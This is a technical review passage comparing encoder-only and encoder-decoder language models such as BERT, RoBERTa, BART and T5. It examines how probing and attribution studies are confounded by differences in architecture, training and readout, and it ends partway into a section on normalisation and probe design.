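# Comparing encoder-only and encoder-decoder language models with the same interpretability methods

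## The two architectures and the three kinds of method

Encoder-only and encoder-decoder models are two families of neural language model that share most of their parts. Both descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. The transformer replaced the recurrent layers of earlier systems with attention, an operation that updates the vector for one word with information from the vectors of other words. The original transformer had an encoder, a stack of layers that read the source sentence, and a decoder, a second stack that wrote the translation. BERT (Google, 2018) keeps only the encoder, while T5 (Google, 2019) and BART (Facebook, 2019) keep both stacks. Decoder-only models such as GPT are a separate family.

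Researchers often use probing, attribution or neuron-level analysis to study the internals of language models. Since BERT and T5 both contain an encoder, a researcher can apply the same tool to both and get a number for each. It is much harder to tell whether the two numbers measure the same thing, and whether a gap between them comes from the architecture rather than the data, the training objective or the tool.

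Decoder-only models now dominate. Yi Tay, in *What happened to BERT & T5?*, attributes the decline of BERT-style models mostly to people wanting one model for every task, whereas BERT needs a separate output layer for each. New encoder-only and encoder-decoder models still appear. The encoder-only ModernBERT came out at the end of 2024, and the Ettin suite, which pairs encoder-only with decoder-only models, in 2025. Google released the encoder-decoder T5Gemma in 2025 and then its successor, T5Gemma 2. But most direct comparisons of encoder-only and encoder-decoder models date from 2019 to 2024 and concern BERT, T5 and their contemporaries, so those models matter most here.

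### One sentence through BERT

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, illustrate the training of T5 with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". BERT's tokenizer splits this sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token becomes a vector, 768 numbers long in the base model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, build this vector by adding three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for its segment, which is whichever of two input texts the token belongs to.

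These vectors pass through 12 layers, each with two sub-layers. The first sub-layer is self-attention, which runs several "heads" in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula for decoder-only models, where a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without that limit, one head computes for token $i$

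$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{head}(x_i)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O .$$

Here $x_i$ is the current vector of token $i$, the $W$ matrices are learned, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The product $x_iW_Q$ is the query, $x_jW_K$ is the key, and $x_jW_V$ is the value. The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into positive weights that sum to one, so the head's output is a weighted average of transformed vectors. When token $i$ is "party", $j$ runs over the whole sentence, including "last week".

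The second sub-layer, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately, computing $\text{FFN}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. In BERT-base, it expands the token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function $g$ to each number, and reduces the result to 768 again. Information therefore moves between tokens only in the attention sub-layer.

A residual connection adds the output of each sub-layer to its input. Ignoring normalisation, the vector for "party" at the top of BERT-base is therefore its input embedding plus 24 updates. Models differ in where they normalise. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalise at the output of each block and modern ones before it. BERT follows the early design, so it rescales the running sum after every update. T5 normalises only the copy of the vector that enters a sub-layer and does not rescale the running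 sum. Vectors from the same layer of the two models can therefore differ considerably in scale, regardless of what they encode, and this difference can affect a probe.

BERT makes its predictions directly from the vectors at the top of its stack. To predict a hidden word, it passes the final vector at that word's position through a small output network and a softmax over the vocabulary. To classify a whole sentence, users add a new output layer that takes the final vector of the classification token as input. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until fine-tuning, which matters for anyone who wants a sentence-level readout from BERT without fine-tuning it.

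### The same sentence through T5

T5's encoder works much like BERT's. Raffel and colleagues sized the base model so that each of its stacks resembles BERT-base, with 12 layers, 12 heads, a width of 768 and a feed-forward width of 3,072. Apart from normalisation, the clearest difference in the encoder is how it represents position. T5 adds a learned number to each attention score, chosen by the distance between the two tokens, instead of adding a position vector to the input. Each head has 32 such numbers, shared across layers, and all distances beyond 128 tokens get the same one. A probe for word position could therefore find it in BERT's input embeddings but not in T5's.

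After its last layer the T5 encoder predicts no word. It delivers one final vector $e_j$ for each input token, and the decoder begins to write. The decoder has self-attention and a feed-forward layer too, but its self-attention is causal: an output token can draw on itself and on what came before it, never on what comes later. Between these two sub-layers sits cross-attention. The formula stays the same except that the keys and values now come from the encoder:

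$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)(e_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{head}(x_i)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,e_jW_VW_O .$$

Changing this one letter has several effects. The index $i$ now counts output tokens and $j$ counts input tokens, so the grid of weights no longer has a diagonal, where self-attention has $a_{ii}$, the weight a token gives to its own vector. In cross-attention, a token's own earlier vector is carried forward only by the residual connection. The $e_j$ also stay the same across decoder layers, so even the lowest layer reads the encoder's finished output, as Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) make explicit for their model in *BART*. Cross-attention is also the only route from the input sentence to the output.

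BERT's top layer feeds directly into word prediction, while training shapes T5's top encoder layer only through what the decoder can do with it. The last layer of T5's encoder may therefore not correspond to the last layer of BERT. It might function more like a somewhat lower BERT layer, with BERT's final layers doing part of the work that T5 leaves to its decoder. This is a hypothesis, but any layer-by-layer comparison depends on an assumption about which layers correspond, and that assumption is usually unstated.

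### Three ways to corrupt a sentence

All the models here learn by denoising, which means they are trained to restore corrupted text. The three objectives differ in how they mark the corruption and in how much text the model must generate. In the table, the same three words, "for", "inviting" and "last", are removed for each objective. The black square is a mask symbol, and the numbered circles are T5's sentinels, special tokens that each mark one gap.

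| Objective | Input | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling (BERT) | Thank you ■ ■ me to your party apple week. | "for", "inviting" and "last", each at its own position |
| Span corruption (T5) | Thank you ① me to your party ② week. | ① for inviting ② last ③ |
| Text infilling (BART) | Thank you ■ me to your party ■ week. | Thank you for inviting me to your party last week. |

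BERT's training picks 15% of the positions at random. It replaces 80% of them with the mask symbol and 10% with a random word, such as the stray "apple", and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues leave some of the chosen positions unmasked to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, where the mask symbol never appears. BERT is also trained on next sentence prediction, in which it judges whether the second of two texts actually followed the first.

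T5's training drops 15% of the tokens, in spans that average three tokens in the final models. One sentinel token replaces each span, whatever its length, and the decoder writes out only the missing spans. BART's training masks 30% of the tokens, in spans whose lengths are drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 3. A span of length zero inserts a mask where nothing is missing. BART's training also shuffles the order of the sentences, which has no effect when the input is a single sentence.

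T5 and BART take almost the same input but produce different outputs. BART's decoder reproduces the entire text, so it has a state for every word of the original. T5's decoder produces only the missing words and the gap markers, so it has states only for those. BERT fills each gap in place and independently of the others, so its prediction for "inviting" cannot use its prediction for "for". Both decoders generate "for" first and can use it when predicting "inviting".

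Tay argues that the training objective is separate from the architecture. He describes span corruption as a transformation of the data, not a new loss function. One can train a decoder-only model on it, or an encoder-decoder on ordinary next-word prediction. Raffel and colleagues varied the objective within a fixed encoder-decoder. The model scored 82.96 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, when the decoder had to restore the full text after BERT-style noise, and 83.28 when it had to write only the missing spans. The gap is small, since ten runs of the same baseline had a standard deviation of 0.235. However, equal task scores are weak evidence of equal internal vectors, and the experiment included no encoder-only model.

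### What else differs between the released models

A comparison of BERT with T5 changes much more than the presence of a decoder.

| Model | Objective | Data | Tokenizer | Position | Layer normalisation | Depth and width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked language modelling, next sentence prediction | BooksCorpus (800M words), English Wikipedia (2,500M words) | WordPiece, 30,000 | Vector added to the input | After each sub-layer | 12 layers × 768 (base); 24 × 1,024 (large) |
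| RoBERTa | Masked language modelling with changing masks | 160 GB of news, books, stories and web text | Byte-level byte-pair encoding | As BERT | As BERT | As BERT |
| BART | Text infilling, sentence shuffling | The same 160 GB | GPT-2's byte-pair encoding | Vector added to the input | After each sub-layer | 6+6 × 768 (base); 12+12 × 1,024 (large) |
| mBART | As BART, with 35% of words masked | Web text in 25 languages | SentencePiece, 250,000 | As BART | Before each sub-layer in the released code, plus one on top of each stack | 12+12 × 1,024 |
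| T5 | Span corruption, mixed with supervised tasks | C4, about 750 GB of cleaned English web text | SentencePiece, 32,000 | Number added to attention scores | Before each sub-layer, rescaling only | 6+6 × 512 (small); 12+12 × 768 (base); 24+24 × 1,024 (large) |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained differently. It drops next sentence prediction and, as *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) summarises, masks different tokens each time a sentence is repeated. *problemConquero at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) also lists a larger byte-level vocabulary among the changes. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was undertrained, and that with better settings the same design matched or beat every model published after it. If training alone can improve an encoder-only model that much, a gap between BERT and T5 is weak evidence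 about the effect of a decoder. The models also differ widely in how much text they were trained on. Raffel and colleagues estimate that BERT saw about 137 billion tokens in pre-training, RoBERTa about 2.2 trillion, and their own final T5 models about 1 trillion.

The final T5 models were pre-trained on labelled tasks as well as span corruption, whereas BERT's pre-training included no such tasks. This difference matters especially for probing, because information that a probe finds in a T5 encoder, such as whether one sentence implies another, may have been learned from the labelled examples.

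The closest match among the released models is large RoBERTa and large BART. Lewis and colleagues trained BART for 500,000 steps on RoBERTa's data, with RoBERTa's batch size of 8,000. The two models score almost equally on many tasks, and both reach an F1 of 94.6 on version 1.1 of the SQuAD question-answering benchmark. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammaticality, RoBERTa leads by 68.0 to 62.8. The models are still not strictly matched, because their training objectives differ and RoBERTa has 24 bidirectional layers while BART has 12.

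mBART is a multilingual BART from Liu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation*. They added a normalisation step on top of both stacks because it made training at low numerical precision more stable. A choice that someone made to keep the training run from diverging thus becomes, years later, a variable in studies of what the layers encode.

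### Probe, attribution and neuron

A **probe** is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains on vectors from a frozen language model. To probe for part of speech, for example, the researcher collects the layer-6 vectors of many words, labels each word, trains the classifier, and tests it on words it has not seen. If it labels "party" and other new words correctly, the vectors contain the information in a form this classifier can extract. This does not show whether the model uses that information. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts explanation methods by architecture, also repeats the well-known objection that a high score may reflect what the classifier learned from its own training data more than what the model represents.

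**Attribution** methods score how much each input token mattered for a particular output. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to each token's embedding and uses its length, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\rVert$, as the token's score. A large score means that a small change to that embedding would change the output a lot. Variants multiply the gradient by the embedding or average it along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. Another approach removes a token and records how far the probability of the output falls. BERT has one set of tokens to score, its input, while T5 has two, the input tokens and the output tokens already generated. When T5 fills the gap in the example, "inviting" may depend as much on the "for" that the decoder has just produced as on anything in the source sentence, and scores over the source alone will miss that.

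Methods at the level of the **neuron** study what a single dimension responds to, or what changes when one alters it. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values inside the feed-forward layer, just after the non-linear function $g$, and say "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. Other authors also call each of the 768 output dimensions of a layer a neuron. The distinction matters because $g$ acts on each hidden value separately, which makes those values more likely to carry a meaning of their own. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the internal vectors and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output. BERT-base has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of 12 layers, 36,864 in all, and T5-base has that many in each stack. Neuron 500 of one model has no natural counterpart in the other, so a comparison must either pair neurons by some rule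 or compare totals and distributions.

### What to compare with what

Palikhe and colleagues write that probing extends to encoder-decoder models, though cross-attention makes interpretation harder, and they say something similar about attribution. They are right that these methods can be run on both architectures, but that doesn't guarantee comparable results. A script that extracts vectors from "layer 12" will run on both BERT-base and T5-base. BERT's vector is about to be turned into a word prediction, while T5's is meant for a decoder. Whether the two probing accuracies can be compared depends on which parts of the models the researcher has matched, and there are three ways to match them.

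An **encoder-with-encoder** comparison sets BERT beside T5's encoder and ignores the decoder. In both encoders, every layer has access to the whole sentence, and both produce one vector per token. The comparison also has a basis in practice, as Tay recalls that engineers who found the decoder inconvenient took the encoder out of encoder-decoder models and used it about as successfully as BERT. This is the most natural of the comparisons and probably the safest, but aligning tokens and layers can be difficult. The tokenizers may split a word into different pieces, so the measurement depends partly on how the researcher pools them. Matching layers by number can also be misleading, since layer 6 is the top of BART-base's encoder but the middle of BERT-base.

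An encoder and a decoder can be compared within a single model, which holds the training data and tokenizer constant, but it is difficult to decide what input to give the decoder. For question answering, Lewis and colleagues give the complete document to both BART's encoder and its decoder, and use the decoder's top vector to represent each word. For "party", that vector draws on the preceding words through self-attention and on the rest of the sentence only through the encoder. Pre-training also teaches BART's decoder to predict the next word, so its vector at "party" is used to predict "last", while BERT's vector at a masked "party" is used to predict "party" itself. If a part-of-speech probe does worse on the decoder, this one-word shift could be one reason, regardless of how much grammatical information the decoder encodes. The problem is worse with T5, because span corruption never trains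 the decoder to reproduce the full input.

In a **whole-model comparison**, the researcher treats each model as a function from text to an answer and asks, for example, which words led it to call a film review positive. BERT answers through a new output layer with one score per label. T5 writes the label as a word, whose probability also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Raffel and colleagues note that T5 could therefore answer "hamburger", although they never saw a trained model produce a word outside the labels. An attribution method that differentiates the output therefore differentiates a different quantity in each model. The models also differ in size. T5-base has about 220 million parameters and BERT-base 110 million, yet they need roughly similar computation for a one-word answer, because the input passes only through T5's encoder and the decoder has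 very little to write. An experimenter can match the models on parameters or on computation, but not both.

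## Probing studies of released models

The easiest way to compare the two architectures is to download released models and run the same probes on all of them. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) did this in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* for discourse, meaning the relations between the sentences and clauses of a text. Of the seven models they probed, four are encoder-only: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant with about a tenth of the parameters) and ELECTRA (which learns to spot words that a second network has swapped into the text). GPT-2 is decoder-only, and BART and T5 are encoder-decoder models. All seven have 12 layers, which BART and T5 split into six in the encoder and six in the decoder.

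### Seven models and seven tasks

Koto and colleagues froze each model, trained a small neural network (a probe) on the vectors from one layer at a time, and averaged the results over three runs. Three of their tasks come from Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes a text as a tree whose smallest units are typically clauses or sentences. In segmentation, the probe predicts the boundaries between units. In nuclearity prediction, it predicts which of two linked units carries the main point and which supports it. In relation prediction, it classifies the link between them using one of 18 labels, such as elaboration.

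The other four tasks require the probe to pick the next sentence of a news passage from four candidates, put three to seven shuffled sentences back in order, choose the connective between two clauses (such as "while" or "although") from 15 options, and pick the better of two endings for a four-sentence story. The table gives the best score from any layer, using rank correlation for sentence ordering, F1 for segmentation and accuracy for the rest.

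| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | BART encoder | BART decoder | T5 encoder | T5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Sentence ordering | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Connective | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Nuclearity | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Relation | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
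| Segmentation | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Story ending | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Koto and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa and BART capture discourse best, though BART does so only in its encoder. BERT, their baseline, did surprisingly well, mostly in layers 7 to 10. T5 did poorly despite having the most training data. They suggest that BART's decoder is specialized for generating text and so is worse at understanding it, citing a similar drop in T5 as support. In their survey, Palikhe and colleagues repeat this explanation for weak decoder layers.

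### What the decoder loses

The per-layer scores support this explanation less than the summary suggests. On six of the seven tasks, BART's best decoder layer comes within 0.03 of its best encoder layer. The decoder scores higher on story endings, which Koto and colleagues consider harder than next sentence prediction because it requires common sense. The decoder does much worse only on segmentation, where the score drops from 0.89 in the encoder to 0.47 in the decoder.

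The segmentation task alone produces the headline result. To rank the models overall, Koto and colleagues rescale each task's 84 scores (seven models, 12 layers each) to run from 0 to 1, then average over tasks. Applying their formula to the scores in their appendix gives 0.85 for BART's best encoder layer and 0.80 for its best decoder layer. Without segmentation, the figures are 0.86 and 0.88, a tie given the rounding in the published scores.

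Segmentation is also the only task in which the probe labels individual tokens; in the others it uses a vector for a whole sentence or passage. Whether a new unit starts at a given word can depend on later words, and self-attention gives a decoder token no access to those. GPT-2, which has the same restriction, reaches only 0.42 on segmentation. The decoder's one-word shift may matter too, since it would hurt a task that depends on exact positions but would hardly change an average over a sentence. I think both are more likely causes than a general weakness in understanding, at least for BART.

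Performance does fall in T5's decoder on other tasks. On next sentence prediction, accuracy falls from 0.87 at its best in the encoder to 0.68 in the last decoder layer, and on sentence ordering the correlation falls from 0.35 to 0.20. These drops fit the paper's explanation, but they could also come from giving T5's decoder full passages, which it never received in pre-training.

Models of source code show a similar pattern. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, trained linear probes on two encoder-decoder models, PLBART (a BART for code) and CodeT5 (a T5 for code). For each task, they selected the best encoder layer and the best decoder layer. The table shows mean absolute error for tree depth and error rates for the other tasks, so lower is always better.

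| Task | What the probe receives | PLBART encoder | PLBART decoder | CodeT5 encoder | CodeT5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of a token in the syntax tree | One token | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| Is this variable declared? | One variable | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.014 | 0.061 |
| Is this variable the wrong one? | One variable | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.046 | 0.176 |
| Data flow between two tokens | Two tokens | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.230 |
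| Name of a hidden variable | Average over its occurrences | 0.186 | 0.194 | 0.162 | 0.211 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Average over the snippet | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
| Does the program solve the problem? | Average over the snippet | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.228 | 0.268 |
| Is the code readable? | Average over the snippet | 0.226 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.246 |

Troshin and Chirkova conclude that decoder states do worse than encoder states or about as well in almost all tasks. The exception is tree depth, where PLBART's decoder is clearly better. The largest relative losses are again on tasks about single tokens. CodeT5's probe error for detecting a wrong variable is almost four times as high with decoder states as with encoder states, but the two are level on readability. Small gaps on readability mean little, since the dataset has only 200 examples and CodeT5-base gets an error of 0.221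 elsewhere in the same paper.

Troshin and Chirkova attribute the decoder-only CodeGPT2's weak results on wrong variables to the model seeing only the left context. A decoder with cross-attention partly shares this limitation. The loss is also larger in CodeT5 than in PLBART on most tasks, possibly because PLBART is trained, like BART, to write out the full text.

Troshin and Chirkova explain the decoder's results by pointing to the encoder, which supplies rich representations to the decoder and is therefore a better place to extract information from. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, offer some evidence that the encoder's output affects what the decoder writes. They fine-tuned BART and T5 to turn sets of facts into sentences, then tested whether the encoder's output could be used to predict which entities the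 generated text would leave out. Both a trained classifier and a simple comparison of vector similarity could detect many of the omissions. Changing BART's decoding strategy left many omissions in place, which suggests that the strategy was not the main cause. The study has no encoder-only model, and BERT would be hard to include because it has no decoder to generate text that could be checked against the probe's predictions.

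### One token or an average

Koto and colleagues used different readouts for different models. For text classification tasks, they used the classification token for BERT and ALBERT, following standard practice. For the other five models, they averaged the token vectors of each text and fed the concatenated averages to the probe.

The choice between probing the classification token and probing an average over the tokens matters most in the early layers. Before layer 1, the classification token has the same vector for every input, so after layer 1 it holds only the information gathered in one round of attention. An average over the tokens already includes every word. On next sentence prediction, the two models probed through the classification token score 0.36 and 0.34 at layer 1, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, while all five averaged models score at least 0.77. On sentence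 ordering, where Koto and colleagues averaged for every model, BERT's first layer scores 0.28, in the middle of a range from 0.26 to 0.30. Most of BERT's apparent weakness in its early layers therefore probably comes from probing the classification token.

The effect reverses in the upper layers. Koto and colleagues reran BERT with averaging and report in the appendix that it generally does worse than the classification token in the last layers. BERT's good main results therefore depend partly on the classification token, which they did not use for BART. A fair comparison, with averaging for both models, would lower BERT's results in the upper layers.

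Next sentence prediction complicates this further, because BERT's pre-training used this same token for it. The direct benefit looks small. BERT reaches 0.99 on that task, but RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BART reach 0.96 or 0.97 without having trained on it. An indirect benefit is harder to rule out, since BERT has the best scores of all seven models on connectives, nuclearity and relations, which are also about pairs of texts. But ELECTRA, with averaged vectors and no next sentence prediction, comes within 0.01 of BERT on all three, so a model can reach such scores without that training.

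### Which layers correspond

BERT and BART differ in where discourse is easiest to extract, but which one peaks earlier depends on how one measures depth. On nuclearity, BERT peaks at layer 8 and BART's encoder at layer 6, so BART's peak is two layers closer to the input. Relative to the depth of the encoder, BART peaks later, at the very top, while BERT peaks two thirds of the way up. If one counts BART's encoder and decoder together as 12 layers, its encoder peak is at the halfway point, which is again earlier than BERT's.

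Whether layers are matched by number or by relative depth also determines which model looks better. For relation prediction, the next table pairs each layer of BART's encoder first with the BERT or RoBERTa layer with the same number, then with the one at the same relative depth (for example, layer 3 of 6 with layer 6 of 12).

| BART encoder layer | BART | BERT, same number | BERT, same relative depth | RoBERTa, same number | RoBERTa, same relative depth |
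|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

BART beats BERT at every layer when layers are matched by number, but BERT wins three of the six comparisons when they are matched by relative depth. The comparison with RoBERTa is cleaner, because Koto and colleagues used averaged vectors for both models and both were trained on the same text. BART matches or beats RoBERTa at every layer when layers are matched by number. When they are matched by relative depth, BART trails slightly through the first four layers and then leads by 0.06 at the top.

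Koto and colleagues' overall conclusion about BART also depends on which layers are compared. BART has the highest normalised average at each of layers 1 to 5. When each model is scored at its best layer, however, ELECTRA comes first with 0.91, followed by RoBERTa with 0.88, BART with 0.85 and BERT with 0.81.

Within one architecture, relative depth seems to be the better guide. Koto and colleagues also probed BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and its nuclearity score peaks at layer 16, exactly twice the depth of the peak in BERT-base. This rule may not extend to BART, because the two architectures differ in their last layers. RoBERTa's nuclearity score falls from 0.61 to 0.56 over its last three layers, and its scores on most of the other tasks fall too, while the nuclearity score of BART's encoder stays level. This fits the hypothesis that the decoder in an encoder-decoder model does what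 the last layers do in an encoder-only model. In that case BART's layer 6 would correspond to something like layer 9 or 10 of RoBERTa, and matching layers by either number or relative depth would be wrong. The segmentation results fit this hypothesis less well, since the score of BART's encoder also drops sharply on that task, from 0.82 to 0.62 in its last layer.

Verbal descriptions of layer depth are also imprecise. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of interpretability research on syntax, finds that probing studies most often report the strongest syntactic information in the middle layers, but it notes that the line between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective and varies between studies. Troshin and Chirkova find their best code representations mostly in "middle layers (4–10)", although PLBART's encoder has only six layers.

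### The last layer as a common standard

Large benchmarks often probe the last layer of every model. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the last layers of 59 language models, using 208 datasets on morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They ranked the models by mean winning rate, which measures how often a model beats the others. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, five encoder-only models averaged 52% and six decoder-only models averaged 21%.

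The encoder-decoder results come from a separate comparison of model sizes, in which the T5 family has winning rates of 40–70% and Pythia, a decoder-only family, has rates of 20–60%. T5 improves most clearly above a billion parameters. FLAN-UL2, an encoder-decoder model with 20 billion parameters, ranks first overall.

These numbers do not establish that encoder-decoder models match or beat encoder-only ones, because the models also differ in size and training. The 52% is for models of about BERT's size, while the T5 range extends to 11 billion parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, also contributes to FLAN-UL2's lead. It raised UL2's winning rate by 12% overall and by 41% on morphology. The same kind of tuning raised the 11-billion-parameter T5's rate by only 1% overall, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it. T5's pre-training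 also overlaps with the test material, since one of its labelled tasks uses the same collection of film-review sentences as the sentiment task in Holmes. This affects only one of the 208 datasets, so it cannot explain much of the ranking.

Probing only the last layer also affects the architectures differently. On relation prediction, RoBERTa would score 0.56 instead of its best 0.61, while BART's encoder would still get its best score of 0.62. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer captures only part of what a model encodes, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites newer evidence that intermediate layers of large models often hold richer representations than final ones. For T5, the "last layer" could be the top of the encoder or the top of the decoder, which scored 0.86 and 0.68 respectively on Koto and colleagues' next sentence task. Anyone who wants to use a T5 ranking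 from Holmes should first check the released evaluation code to see which of the two the ranking describes.

### T5-small and its decoder

T5's poor results on discourse may have a simpler cause, the model's size. Koto and colleagues chose models of similar size to keep size from distorting the comparison, and their overview lists T5 at 110 million parameters. But their appendix gives the checkpoint as "t5-small", which has roughly half that many parameters, and the six layers per stack match that model. The T5 they tested was therefore much smaller than BERT, and its scores are weak evidence about T5-base.

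The effect of model size is uncertain. Troshin and Chirkova compared CodeT5-small, with 60 million parameters, and CodeT5-base, with 220 million. The larger model did better on the three tasks about variables and about equally well on most others. When naming a hidden variable, for example, its error was 0.162, compared with 0.208 for the smaller model. If discourse behaves like code, T5-base would improve on T5-small in some tasks, but perhaps not enough to match BART. The scale of T5's vectors, which can also affect a probe, would still differ from BART's.

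T5-small also appears in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina, 2022), a study of how linguistic information develops during training. The researchers probed checkpoints of T5 and of MultiBERT, a retrained BERT, on 12 tasks. They took BERT's vectors from its encoder and T5's from the output of its decoder. A lower score for T5 could therefore come from a difference between the models or from the difference between encoder and decoder that Koto and colleagues had found in T5.

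Most other conditions differed as well. MultiBERT trained on books and Wikipedia, and T5 on Wikipedia alone. Voloshina and colleagues measured progress in training steps, but a step covered 256 sentences for MultiBERT and 32 for T5, so at any given step MultiBERT had processed eight times as many sentences. They call the comparison "indicative only" and warn against attributing the difference in quality to architecture. Both models stopped improving between 500,000 and 600,000 steps, and the authors infer from such similarities that acquisition generally does not depend on the architecture. This inference is no safer than the opposite one, because two models can follow similar curves when their differences in data, batch size and readout happen to cancel out.

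Four of the 12 tasks came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Voloshina and colleagues used no trained probe for these tasks. They masked each word in turn, added up the probabilities that the model assigned to the original words, and counted a success when the grammatical sentence had the higher total. T5 scored close to zero. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a lack of grammatical knowledge alone cannot explain the result. Voloshina and colleagues explain that BERT and T5 fill masks differently, so the test needs to be adapted for T5. The near-zero score made this problem obvious, but if the mismatch had lowered T5's score only to 60%, the result might well have been mistaken for a finding about its grammar.

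### Differences within each family

Recent probing work has shifted towards comparisons other than encoder-only against encoder-decoder. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced the Ettin suite, whose models share the same data and training recipe, but the suite includes no encoder-decoder models. *Where meaning lives* (2026) examines encoder and decoder language models layer by layer for psycholinguistic features, which are properties psychologists use to study how people process words. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares a new encoder design with three baseline encoders using Flash-Holmes, a version of Holmes that needs about 3% as much computation.

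Among the older released models, the differences within a family are as large as the differences between families. On Koto and colleagues' normalised average, the best layers of the encoder-only models range from 0.66 for ALBERT to 0.91 for ELECTRA. BART (0.85) falls inside that range, and T5-small (0.63) falls just below it. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but differ by 0.36 on segmentation, while RoBERTa and BART's encoder differ by 0.03. RoBERTa and BART share their training text and tokenisation method, and either could matter more here than the presence of a decoder. This BERT checkpoint also discards capital letters, which could matter more too.

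The code models divide in a similar way. Troshin and Chirkova found that CodeT5, an encoder-decoder model, and GraphCodeBERT, an encoder-only model, had the best or equal-best results. Both were trained with objectives designed for code. Both do well on tasks about variables, and GraphCodeBERT does best at predicting data flow, which was part of its pre-training.

Probing a released model can show that a given classifier recovers a given property from one of that checkpoint's vectors. This is useful to someone who plans to build on the checkpoint, but it cannot isolate the effect of a decoder, because no two of these models differ only in whether they have one. Probing more layers or adding more tasks would not change this. Isolating the effect requires training both kinds of model on the same data.

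## How normalisation and probe design can create or hide a difference

Training both kinds of model on the same data would remove many confounds, but the probe can introduce others. A probe's score can depend on the norm of the vectors, how far a few large dimensions outweigh the rest, and how long the probe trains. Because BERT and T5 normalise at different points, probing can produce a gap between models that encode a property equally well, or hide a real one.

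### A jump in T5's last layer

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, compared encoder-only, encoder-decoder and decoder-only models on the meaning of whole sentences. Their main task uses pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Nikolaev and Padó converted each rating into a difference $d_{ij}$ between 0 (same meaning) and 1 (unrelated). For BERT-style models and for T5's encoder, they averaged a sentence's token vectors at one layer into a sentence vector $r_i$. They then trained a matrix $M$ to minimise

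$$\left(\lVert Mr_i-Mr_j\rVert_2-d_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

The probe searches for a subspace in which the distance between two sentences matches their difference in meaning. The number of rows in $M$ sets the number of dimensions in that subspace. Nikolaev and Padó tried powers of two from 2 to 512, as well as the model's full width. The final score is the rank correlation between the projected distances and the human ratings, so only the order of the distances matters. They also computed this score from the original vectors, without projection.

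| Model and projection | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 64 dimensions | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa-large, 64 dimensions | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa-large, no projection | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
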